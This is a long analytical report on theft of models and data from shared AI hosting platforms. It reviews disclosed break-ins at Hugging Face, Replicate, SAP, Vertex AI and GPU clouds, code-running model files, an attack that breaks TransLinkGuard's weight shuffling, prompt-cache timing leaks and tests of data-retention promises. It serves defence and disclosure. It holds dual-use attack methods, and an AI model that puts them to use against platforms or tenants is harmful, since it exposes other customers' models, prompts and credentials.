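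CloakLM did not measurably slow the models once they were running. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or around two and a half minutes for a 140 GB checkpoint. With it, copying 48 GB out of GPU memory took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds, a delay that would still be short for an undetected attacker.

The memory test offers limited reassurance because the attacker tried to rebuild the model only by testing different orders of memory segments. A better attacker could examine the weights themselves. Suppose the clinic has fine-tuned all the weights of a public model with 8 billion parameters. The model fills about 7,600 pages, and most probably still closely resemble pages of the public original. Matching the two sets would take at most 58 million comparisons, which a computer could do quickly. Jain and colleagues did not test this, and they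 say their aim is to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

### Shielding part of a model

Another approach keeps a small secret in protected processor memory and leaves the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. Researchers developed it mainly for models on users' own devices, where protected memory may be too small or slow for a whole model.

In one such design, TransLinkGuard, the developer shuffles the rows of a weight matrix W in a secret order before giving it to the GPU. The protected processor has to shuffle the input, a, to match. It first adds random noise, m, so that the GPU can't learn the order by comparing inputs. The GPU multiplies the result by the shuffled weights. The two shuffles cancel, leaving

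(a + m)W = aW + mW.

The processor subtracts mW and has the correct answer, aW. But calculating mW takes as much work as the multiplication it was trying to avoid. To save time, a designer can prepare a few noise vectors in advance, n₁ to n_K, along with their products with W. Each new mask is then a random mixture of them:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_Kn_K.

With ten prepared vectors, the time per layer of Llama 3 8B fell from 70 milliseconds to 0.23.

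Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. Every possible mixture lies in the same ten directions, so an attacker who collects slightly more than ten samples can work out those directions, filter out the noise and recover the secret order. In simulations of the design, their attack recovered one layer's secrets from Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also worked on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

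The same weakness undermines systems that use prepared test inputs to check a GPU's calculations. An attacker can learn to recognise those inputs, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

Generating fresh noise for every calculation would fix the flaw, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. In one test, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds to appear, compared with 3.6 seconds using prepared noise. Mixing a random subset of the prepared vectors doesn't help, because the result still lies in the same few directions.

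Saini and colleagues assume that the attacker owns the device. The operator of a hosted platform could observe an unprotected GPU in much the same way. A tenant would usually do better to rent a GPU with full protection, which runs well-tuned software a few percent more slowly.

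## Authorised break-ins at single platforms

Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly used ordinary accounts on hosted platforms to reach models or data they should not have been able to read. They reported the flaws privately before publishing them. Most of these break-ins began with a model or program that ran the researchers' own code on the platform's machines.

### Model files that run code

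Python's *pickle* format, which many PyTorch models use, saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions, so a pickle file can run code its author chose as soon as someone loads it. A platform that serves customers' pickle models therefore lets customers run their own code on it.

Newer formats try to prevent model files from running code during loading. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared how five widely used machine-learning libraries and five model-sharing sites deal with this problem. They then looked for flaws in two loaders whose developers advertise security, and found three new ones in each. The loaders were the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which saves models from the scikit-learn library. All six flaws let a model file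 run code during loading.

Keras and Skops describe a model in JSON, a text format that contains no programs. Their loaders turn the description into calls to Python functions, but didn't properly check which functions a file could name. Keras responded to the first report by accepting only a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues then found a function inside Keras that switches safe mode off, and had a model file call it. They also found that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting, without warning, for files in an older format.

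The developers have fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team, which receives reports about Keras, told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary.

Scanning uploaded files is not a reliable substitute. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three "Unsafe" and never finished scanning one. It labelled the other two, both Skops files, "Safe", because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe". Yet 39 of the 53 experienced practitioners in the researchers' survey, a small sample, said they would be more comfortable loading shared models from a site with such scanners.

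Formats that can express less are safer. A file that holds only weights has little room for code, but the program that defines the model must then come from elsewhere and may be malicious. The ONNX format restricts models to a fixed set of operations, which makes hidden code unlikely. Digregorio and colleagues did not test Safetensors, though Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it.

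Safer formats mainly protect a customer who loads a stranger's model. They do less for a hosted platform, where the attacker is a customer who can choose any format the platform accepts. Training a model usually means running the customer's own script, so many platforms also accept whole programs. These platforms have to assume that the code is hostile and contain it.

### Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

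Wiz, a cloud-security company, tested whether three platforms could confine hostile code, and published its findings between April and July 2024. It uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2 to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files but still ran those it considered dangerous. When the researchers sent the model a prompt, their code ran inside a container.

From the container, Wiz's researchers could reach the *metadata service*, which gives a cloud machine its credentials, and use those credentials to take on the machine's identity. They could then list the other workloads in the cluster and read stored passwords and keys. Wiz says this could have given access to other customers' models, but doesn't describe copying any.

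Hugging Face also hosts customers' applications in a service called Spaces, which isolated running applications well but not the process that built them. During a build, Wiz's code could reach an internal store of packaged applications from several customers and read or overwrite everything there.

Wiz advised Hugging Face to block containers from reaching the metadata service and to require a login for the internal store. Hugging Face says it resolved all the issues and better isolated the places where models run. It kept supporting pickle, with scans and warnings, because many people still use it.

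Replicate's customers package their models as containers, so Wiz could include its own code in one. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a container that held no useful credentials and was hard to escape, but shared a network connection with a trusted Replicate program that fetched work from a central queue. The traffic was unencrypted and the program had already logged in, so Wiz could send its own commands over the connection.

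The queue held requests from many customers. Wiz targeted a second account of its own, intercepted a prompt and the model's answer, and showed that it could change the answer. An attacker could also have sent questions to customers' private models, which would have exposed what the models could do but not their weights.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke wrote that they had known this traffic needed encryption but thought container isolation gave them time. They had missed the shared connection. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after consulting Wiz, they removed the containers' low-level network access. By 20 February they were also encrypting all internal traffic from the containers.

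The most extensive access came at SAP AI Core, which trains and runs models for SAP's business customers. Wiz's *SAPwned* starts from a basic customer account, which could run training code by design. A network filter kept that code away from SAP's internal systems, but its rules exempted the filter's own user ID, and SAP let customers run programs under that ID.

Behind the filter, several services asked for no password:

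- Six file shares held code and training data, in folders sorted by customer.
- A logging server revealed keys to an Amazon storage bucket full of logs.
- A deployment service revealed credentials for SAP's internal software stores, and then let Wiz make itself administrator of the whole cluster.

An administrator could read customers' models and datasets, along with the credentials SAP held for their accounts at Amazon and elsewhere. Wiz confirmed this by retrieving its own account's credentials in plaintext. For a tenant like the clinic, a thief with those credentials could reach the original patient records as well as the trained model.

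Wiz reported its findings to SAP in January 2024, and SAP issued its first fix three weeks later. Wiz bypassed that fix using two new flaws, and SAP finished the repairs in May.

Wiz's Ben-Sasson and Riancho told the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 that they had reached Replicate's shared queue a second time. A flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs let them read the host machine's files, where they found the queue's password. Encrypting the traffic had closed the earlier route, but customers still shared the queue, and anyone with the password could read it.

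At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the same NVIDIA flaw led to credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. Those credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, but Wiz found another in the same software in 2025.

### Fine-tuned models on Google's Vertex AI

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated whether a malicious model could steal the other models in the same customer's account. An employee of the customer might deploy such a model after downloading it from a public site.

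Google groups a customer's resources into *projects*. It runs deployed models in a separate project that it owns but dedicates to that customer's project. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes a test in which researchers deployed an altered model alongside others in their own test environment. The model ran under a service identity that could read resources but not change them. Read access was enough to list all the models deployed from the project and copy their files.

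The copied files included adapters for fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for these models, but the adapters were still in storage that the identity could read. How much a thief would gain depends on the base model. An adapter for a closed Google model would be hard to run elsewhere, though a thief might still learn something from it about the training data.

Unit 42 also found that anyone allowed to create a training job could take on the job's identity, which had access to all the storage in the customer's project. Google fixed the specific flaws Unit 42 reported.

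In 2026 Unit 42 again stole models through the same serving identity, this time starting from outside the victim's project, as its *Pickle in the Middle* explains. Google's Python software for Vertex AI uploads a model through a temporary storage bucket. If the user didn't choose a bucket, the software derived a predictable name from the project and region. It checked that a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

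An attacker could create the bucket first and receive a copy of the model. The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Google's service read it, and Unit 42's automated replacement took about 1.4 seconds. The replacement ran the attacker's code when the victim deployed it. In the test, that code used the serving identity to read files from other deployments, including a complete trained model. Google's 2024 fix had evidently not removed this access permanently.

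The attack worked only if the victim used the default bucket name in a region where that bucket didn't yet exist. Google made the names unpredictable in March 2026 and added an ownership check in April. It had already patched the same kind of mistake in another part of Vertex AI. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* lists model theft across tenants among the possible results of that earlier flaw.

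Excessive default permissions also remained a problem. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) reported in January that a user with a read-only role could take over the training-job identity that Unit 42 had criticised in 2024. The attack used Ray, a system for spreading work across machines, and gave the user write access to the project's storage. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team.

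Two months later, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported that the identity Google assigned by default to customers' AI agents could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google responded by documenting its service identities more clearly, and advised customers to supply their own identities with narrower permissions. A customer who keeps the default may not know how much a compromised agent could read.

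### How much the tests prove

A successful break-in proves that there was a way into one platform at one time, but not how common such weaknesses are. Wiz got into all three platforms it described in 2024, but that result can't be used to estimate how often platforms are vulnerable, because security companies rarely publish tests that find nothing.

The testers also have a commercial interest. Wiz, Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber, where Shparaga and Hasson work, all sell products for finding such weaknesses, and Hugging Face was using Wiz's products when it published its response. Still, the platforms accepted most of the findings and fixed the flaws, which is stronger evidence than the testers' claims alone.

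Claims about how much data the researchers accessed are less certain. "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts," Ben-Sasson said in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). Wiz's written reports mostly describe what an attacker could have reached. They document access to shared systems in detail, but not the copying of millions of models.

There is little sign that criminals used these paths. Replicate found no evidence of it, and Unit 42 told The Hacker News (2026) that it had seen no attacks using the upload flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the related Vertex AI flaw, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). But these findings depend on logs that may not reveal every attack. Wiz sent its commands at Replicate over a connection that was already authenticated, so they might have been hard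 to distinguish from normal traffic.

Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months. Those files may have been aimed at people who download models rather than at the platform itself. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion in July 2026, which the security company Rapid7 traces to an OpenAI model evaluation.

### Whether encryption would have stopped the testers

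None of the researchers repeated a test with different encryption, so the answers in the table are inferences from how each break-in worked. The last column assumes that each tenant has a separate key for its stored files and a separate identity that can use only that tenant's key and data.

| Break-in | Ordinary encryption at rest | Tenant-specific keys and identities |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, serving models | No help: the stolen credentials belonged to permitted callers | Would limit the damage if the machine's identity could not read other tenants' secrets |
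| Hugging Face, building applications | No help: the store served any caller | Would stop it if the store checked each tenant's identity |
| Replicate, 2024 | No help: the requests were moving over a network | Storage keys would not help, but separate queues and logins would |
| Replicate, through the NVIDIA flaw | No help: the host held the queue's password | Separate queues would protect tenants on other machines |
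| SAP, file shares | No help: the shares served anyone who could connect | Would stop it if SAP encrypted the files before storing them |
| SAP, cluster administrator | No help: the administrator could read running jobs | Little help: the administrator could also collect tenants' credentials |
| DigitalOcean | No help: the host held credentials for the cluster | Would limit the damage if those credentials covered only the host's own tenants |
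| Vertex AI, other models in a project | No help: storage decrypted files for the serving identity | No help: the identity was already limited to one customer's project |
| Vertex AI, hijacked upload | No help: the attacker owned the bucket | No help unless the customer encrypted the model before uploading it |

The evidence that ordinary encryption did not prevent access is clearest for Vertex AI, where Unit 42 copied stored models that Google encrypts by default. Similarly, Wiz read SAP's logs from Amazon S3, which also encrypts by default.

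The Vertex AI break-in also shows that an identity limited to one tenant can still be too broad. Unit 42's malicious model could not use the serving identity to reach other customers' projects, but it could read every model deployed from its own project. Protecting those models from one another would require a separate identity for each deployment, with permission to read only that deployment's files and use only the key that encrypts them.

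At SAP, customers had separate credentials for their outside accounts, but one administrator could read them all. In the earlier 1,000-tenant example, an attacker with that administrator's access could collect 1,000 identities instead of a single powerful one.

In ChaosDB, an earlier break-in at Microsoft's cloud database Cosmos DB, researchers retrieved other tenants' credentials and could decrypt them because the tenants shared a key. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* lists the shared key and a shared administrator certificate among the causes of the break-in. The framework calls for a unique key for each tenant's data, as well as minimal permissions and a separate login for each tenant.

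Encrypting a model before upload would have helped most against the hijacked bucket on Vertex AI. The attacker would have received only ciphertext, and a loader using AES-GCM would have rejected an altered file. But the loader would also have to refuse unencrypted files. The CryptoTensors loader accepts them, so an attacker could still replace the model with an unencrypted one that has different weights, although a Safetensors file should not be able to run code.

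## Tests and surveys across many providers

Tests of many providers have repeatedly found weak separation between tenants, but none gives a reliable rate for the whole market. Some tests examine GPU clouds' internal networks, while others examine settings that customers leave unchanged or what happens to customers' prompts, so their percentages can't be meaningfully averaged.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 GPU clouds

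The widest test of GPU clouds comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates them under the name ClusterMAX. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers, run from April to July 2026.

In earlier rounds the firm mainly checked whether software was up to date. This time it also looked for ways to reach other tenants. The testers discovered no new flaws, but the publicly known ones they used, some more than three years old, were sufficient. They used AI models to write some of the test code. They also interviewed providers and customers about parts of the systems that a tenant can't inspect.

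The testers could see information about other tenants' systems on some clusters. On others, they broke out of containers or read other tenants' data, and at one provider they ran code in another tenant's environment. The exposed information belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and, in one case, a national intelligence agency.

Nanos and colleagues list storage servers that failed to enforce permissions on tenants' volumes, which is their most worrying finding for checkpoints. They mention this in only one line, as one of several ways they saw metadata. They don't report copying anyone's checkpoint, and it is unclear whether they could have read the files.

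### From one tenant's account to another's

One provider shared Kubernetes's control software among its tenants using vCluster, an open-source tool that gives each tenant what looks like a private cluster. vCluster's documentation recommends separate machines for each tenant, but the provider let tenants share machines. The testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical machines.

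The testers then found three more weaknesses. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, no default rule blocked traffic between tenants, and the program that manages each machine was reachable from the public internet. These gave the testers three possible routes to other tenants' credentials and machines, and they built a working attack using one route in an afternoon. To avoid touching a customer's data, they showed that code from their first account could run in a second account that the provider had set up for them.

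One of the real customers sharing the cluster was a company that sells access to open-weight models, partly through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers. An attacker on the same cluster could have read prompts from the company's users, who probably did not know whose machines they were using. The attacker could also have changed the model's answers to send commands to coding agents, some of which run whatever the model returns without asking for approval.

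The testers chased the provider for a few months before it fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following the tool's own recommendations.

### Keys that don't encrypt anything

Several of the failures involved keys, but not encryption keys.

One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that mistakenly included another tenant's machine. They then found that the dashboard fetched its data with an access key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so only the display kept tenants apart. The data included project names, disk use by directory and the traffic of model-serving programs. It contained no weights, but someone could have used it to learn where to look for checkpoints.

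Two other failures concerned InfiniBand, a fast network that links servers in a cluster. InfiniBand separates tenants with *partition keys*, numbers that identify groups of machines called partitions. Two machines can exchange data only if they belong to the same partition.

In the first case, the provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. The testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, and some of the names identified other customers. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and change a second key, which protects the network's directory of machines.

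In the second case, the provider had correctly put the testers' machines in a private partition, but had also put them in the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 machines, but their own four failed a basic connection test with one another. The provider also had not set the key that stops a rogue machine from changing network settings. It replied that it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its normal setup.

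At least one of these findings seems to be older than the April–July tests. In April 2026 a provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a published sentence about visible endpoints. The team said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the test date to November 2025.

| Kind of key | What it does | What an attacker gains if it fails |
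|---|---|---|
| Network partition key | Determines which machines can exchange data | A connection to machines that should be out of reach |
| Access token or login key | Shows that a caller may use a service or machine | Everything the token's owner is allowed to do |
| Encryption key | Makes encrypted data readable | The contents of any file under that key that the attacker can copy |

A failure in the first two rows can undo the protection in the third. Suppose the clinic keeps its fine-tuned model on a GPU cloud, encrypted under its own wrapping key, and a partition mistake lets another tenant connect to the clinic's serving machine. If that machine runs outdated software, the intruder may be able to take it over. They could then use the loading software's token to unwrap the data key, or copy the weights from memory.

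SemiAnalysis did not try this whole sequence, which could fail at several points. A partition mistake alone only opens a connection, and an attacker can do little with that if the software is patched and requires a login. The token may also open only the models that run on that machine, in which case the clinic's other encrypted files stay safe.

On the second InfiniBand cluster, however, the provider's own login key gave administrator access to every machine without a password, so anyone who stole that key would not need the network attack.

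### Reused machines and the computer in the network card

Nanos and colleagues also found machines that passed between tenants without a fresh installation. Many GPU servers contain NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. A fresh installation on the server's system disk doesn't change the card's software, so a tenant who tampered with the card could still affect the next tenant.

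By default, a BlueField card trusts the server's administrator. On a GPU cloud, the administrator is often the tenant, because many providers give tenants full control of the machines they rent. But the provider may be relying on the same card to enforce the firewall between tenants. In early checks at a handful of providers, the testers found at least one server from which a tenant could reach the card's internal computer. They don't report tampering with it.

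NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks this attack. Nanos and colleagues recommend restricting access to the network card and reinstalling its software between tenants. Encrypting stored checkpoints would not replace either step, because the card handles the server's network traffic and, if tampered with, could presumably copy any weights that cross the network unencrypted.

### A container flaw that outlived its fix

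In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025). Wiz had used an earlier flaw in the toolkit to get into Replicate and DigitalOcean.

Before a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrative rights. In vulnerable versions, the helper accepted settings from the container's files. An attacker could use those settings to make the helper run malicious code and take control of the host.

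NVIDIA fixed the flaw by preventing such settings from reaching the helper. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the fixed versions as 1.17.8 of the toolkit and 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs NVIDIA's software across a Kubernetes cluster. The provider with the vCluster problems was running a GPU Operator more than two years old, so it presumably had this flaw too.

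In 2026, SemiAnalysis's testers still escaped from containers at multiple providers. Each time they ended up inside a virtual machine, which they did not try to escape. Such an escape exposes every tenant whose containers share the virtual machine, but it gives a tenant that has the machine to itself little beyond what it already rents. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the vulnerable providers shared virtual machines between tenants and how many gave each tenant its own.

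Slow patching helps explain why the flaw survived. Only a handful of the tested providers automatically tracked security notices, and most of the rest patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Microsoft Azure, which has one of SemiAnalysis's higher ratings, passed the container toolkit check but had an outdated NVIDIA driver. An unnamed, lower-rated provider failed all four version checks in the published comparison. An old version number is weaker evidence than a working attack because it shows only that a known flaw may be present.

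### How far the 25 providers represent the market

SemiAnalysis gives almost no rates. It reports that testers ran code across tenants at one of 25 providers. If the 25 were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. That range may be too low, because the testers built the attack only after seeing warning signs and don't say they tried an attack on every provider.

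The providers also weren't a random sample. They supplied clusters to a firm that was going to rate them, so they had reason to offer their best work. But the provider that skipped part of its setup shows that a test cluster can also be less secure than a normal one.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells research on this market and the article promotes its free checking tool. When some providers were slow or hostile, the firm told their investors and their current and prospective customers about the findings. The article doesn't name the providers that had isolation failures, so customers can't tell from it whether their own provider was among them, and outsiders can't check the claims.

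The strongest evidence is the attack between the testers' own two accounts, which the provider helped arrange. SemiAnalysis says it verified the fixes for some findings and had only the provider's written confirmation for the rest. In the case involving the intelligence agency, the provider fixed the problem in less than a week, and SemiAnalysis verified the fix.

In most of its data, SemiAnalysis also found no clear change in the number of reported software flaws, though it had expected to find that AI had sharply increased that number.

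### Risky defaults in customers' accounts

A provider can separate its tenants well and still give each tenant's own software too much access. Tenable, a security company, looked for settings that grant too much access in its customers' cloud accounts. The data ran from December 2022 to November 2024, according to the Daily Guardian's *Cloud AI Workloads Found Critically Vulnerable*, so it describes the situation two years ago.

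Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 91% of organisations using Amazon SageMaker had at least one notebook with root access, which is the default and gives full administrative control of the machine. Among organisations using Google's Vertex AI notebooks, 77% had at least one running under a default service identity with excessive permissions.

The Google figure matters more for model theft because an intruder can use an over-privileged identity to open files elsewhere in the project, as in Unit 42's tests, whereas root access gives control of one notebook machine.

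Both figures are the percentage of organisations with at least one risky notebook, not the percentage of notebooks at risk. A company with 200 notebooks counts the same whether one or all of them have the setting, and large companies are more likely to have at least one such notebook.

Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* reports that 14% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of training data. A bucket without an explicit block can still be private, so strangers may not have been able to read the data. The report also found that 5% of these organisations had at least one bucket with overly broad permissions.

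Tenable's *Cloud AI Research Report 2026* (2026) used a different measure, so it can't show whether the old defaults have improved. It found that 18% of organisations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on, and that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive. An inactive role may still have permission to decrypt old checkpoints, and deleting it is unlikely to affect its owner.

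Tenable sells tools for finding these problems, and it sampled its own customers. Its figures describe settings inside customers' accounts, many of them inherited from the provider's defaults, and don't measure how often one tenant can reach another.

### Shared prompt caches

Model services can also leak information between customers through how quickly they respond. Before a language model answers, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token of the prompt. Many services save these numbers and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, a technique called *prompt caching*. (Engineers call the numbers "keys" and "values", but these keys have nothing to do with encryption.)

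If customers share a cache, one customer can send a guessed text and time the response. An unusually fast answer suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Encrypting the cache wouldn't help, because the service retrieves the saved numbers for anyone who sends matching text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. (This is not the Gu who studied NVIDIA's protected GPUs.) In the main test, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token of the answer. The attacker also timed completely new prompts for comparison.

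The researchers collected 250 times of each kind. Let F_hit(t) be the share of possibly cached prompts that received an answer within t seconds, and F_miss(t) the same share for new prompts. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)].

They reported caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 samples of each kind, the chance is roughly exp(−250D²), so D has to reach about 0.27. This means that at some point the share of answers that had arrived must be at least 27 percentage points higher for the possibly cached prompts. Such a strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but the test can miss weak or occasional sharing.

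The test detected prompt caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache across all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's model shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

This audit is much easier to check than SemiAnalysis's because Gu and colleagues name every provider and publish their code and data. One co-author co-founded Together AI, one of the providers where the team found no caching, but the team used the same procedure for all 17.

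The practical danger was limited. An attacker could test a specific guess, but the researchers could not reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time. One wrong token prevents a match, and each guess enters the cache, which spoils repeat measurements. Timing was also useless for very short prompts. The risk is greater when the attacker knows most of the text, as with a standard form that has a patient's name near the end.

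None of this exposed weights, although a cache can reveal something about a model's design. Only some designs can reuse cached work on the beginning of a prompt when the rest has changed. Gu and colleagues used this fact to work out the general type of OpenAI's search model, which the company had not disclosed.

The remedy is to give each tenant a separate cache, so that the service looks up saved text by both tenant and prompt. This slows the service only slightly, because different customers seldom send prompts with long identical openings. Gu and colleagues reported their findings in October 2024, and at least five providers made changes. Some, including OpenAI, stopped sharing caches between organisations, and some updated their documentation.

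### How a gateway brought the sharing back

A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers again, this time both directly and through OpenRouter. OpenRouter normally uses its own account with each provider, so the provider sees all of OpenRouter's users as one customer. Users can instead supply credentials for their own provider accounts.

| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter, using customers' own accounts |
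|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Shared: every reported count showed a match | No sharing found |
| Fireworks AI | No sharing found | Shared, judging by response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Slight: 4.8% of probes matched | No sharing found |

Fireworks AI shared its cache between customers in 2024. The direct result suggests that it had since fixed the problem, although Fahey tested a different model. OpenAI's 4.8% is far below Fahey's 50% threshold for this kind of evidence. But two users' random prompts should never match, so even a few matches suggest some sharing.

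The providers separated accounts from one another as designed, but thousands of people were sharing one account. The 1,000-tenant example has the same flaw when a single service identity can use every tenant's key. Fahey suggests that OpenRouter send the provider an identifier for each user, which the provider could use to divide the cache. By the time the paper appeared, OpenRouter had acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but had not responded to Fahey's invitation to view it.

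### Baited prompts and promises not to keep data

Many model services offer *zero data retention*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a promise not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Customers can't inspect the provider's systems to check that it keeps this promise.

Dragos, an industrial-security company, found a partial way to test such promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company sent about two million prompts containing bait. The test ran from July to November 2026, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026). Each prompt contained a web address and fake Amazon credentials that appeared nowhere else, so if anyone used them, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked.

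The details of the results come second-hand from *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos found criminal intrusions at three or more providers, and also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention.

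Opening an address shows that some system read the prompt and acted on it, but not that anyone stored the prompt. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, provided some evidence of storage on 24 November, when it said that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some requests, including zero-retention ones, saved them in logs and automatically opened some of them. It said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties. MiniMax has deleted the saved addresses and turned off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed were affected.

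MiniMax therefore admits to keeping web addresses, but not whole prompts. An address can still be sensitive. If a developer pasted a presigned link to a checkpoint into a prompt, anyone with the saved link could download the file until the link expired.

Dragos also found a marketplace where resellers compete to handle requests at the lowest price. A seller who turned on logging could read and keep customers' prompts. The sellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to its test servers.

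OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the company removed three providers after the Dragos report and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model). Some of those withdrawals were precautionary, so fewer than 125 endpoints may have broken a zero-retention promise. OpenRouter will require evidence before it restores the status, and it plans to run similar tests regularly.

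Such tests can catch a provider only if somebody opens a planted address or tries a planted password. A provider that stored every prompt but did neither would pass.

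## Breaches at hosting companies

Criminals have stolen customers' data from hosted platforms and, in at least one case, parts of customers' models. Where victims have explained what happened, the intruders usually had valid credentials from the start or obtained them soon after getting in. Fireworks AI, which suffered two intrusions in October 2026, is the best-documented case because several of its customers published their own reports.

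### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had used them to read the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Those settings included secrets that customers had stored with Fireworks, such as API keys. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or traffic.

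By 9 November, Fireworks AI had found that the first intrusion also exposed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report.

Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion, which began on 23 October when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that an intruder used the provider the next day to reach the machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. One unnamed source told Bloomberg that this breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

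It isn't clear which intrusion exposed the models. Bloomberg's report links them to the first, in which the intruder had the platform's own credentials, but KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) links them to the second. If the second did expose them, they were presumably on development machines or in storage that those machines could reach, where a customer might not have expected them to be.

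The breach affected a "limited set" of accounts at Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, but this doesn't show that the platform's defences protected the others. The stolen credentials may have worked only for some customers, or the intruder may have had access to every account and taken what looked valuable. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

The phrase "incomplete models" could also mean either checkpoints from unfinished training jobs, which may be almost as good as the final models, or finished models with some files missing, which may be useless by themselves. If a customer had fine-tuned a public model, a thief could fill some of the gaps with layers from the original.

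### Whether encryption protected Fireworks's customers

Fireworks promises in its documentation to encrypt all stored models and adapters, and some customers had been able to use their own keys since the summer. The fullest summary of the November bulletin is *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. Neither that summary nor Greig's report mentions encryption, who held the keys, or whether customers with their own keys lost anything.

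The files were most likely encrypted at rest, but this did not stop the intruder from reading them. If the stolen credentials belonged to software that loads datasets and checkpoints, the storage and key services would have decrypted files for the intruder just as they do for any legitimate job. Files on a development machine could also have been readable copies that someone had made for testing.

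The intruders took datasets and possibly intermediate checkpoints, which are roughly the files that customers could encrypt with their own keys at the time. Such a key would have stopped the theft only if the intruders could not also make Fireworks's software request it.

A customer with its own key can investigate this by checking its cloud provider's log, which should show each time Fireworks asked to unwrap a data key, for requests in October that match none of its jobs. Finding none would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an intruder inside Fireworks could have copied an unwrapped key from the five-minute cache or read files that a genuine job had already opened.

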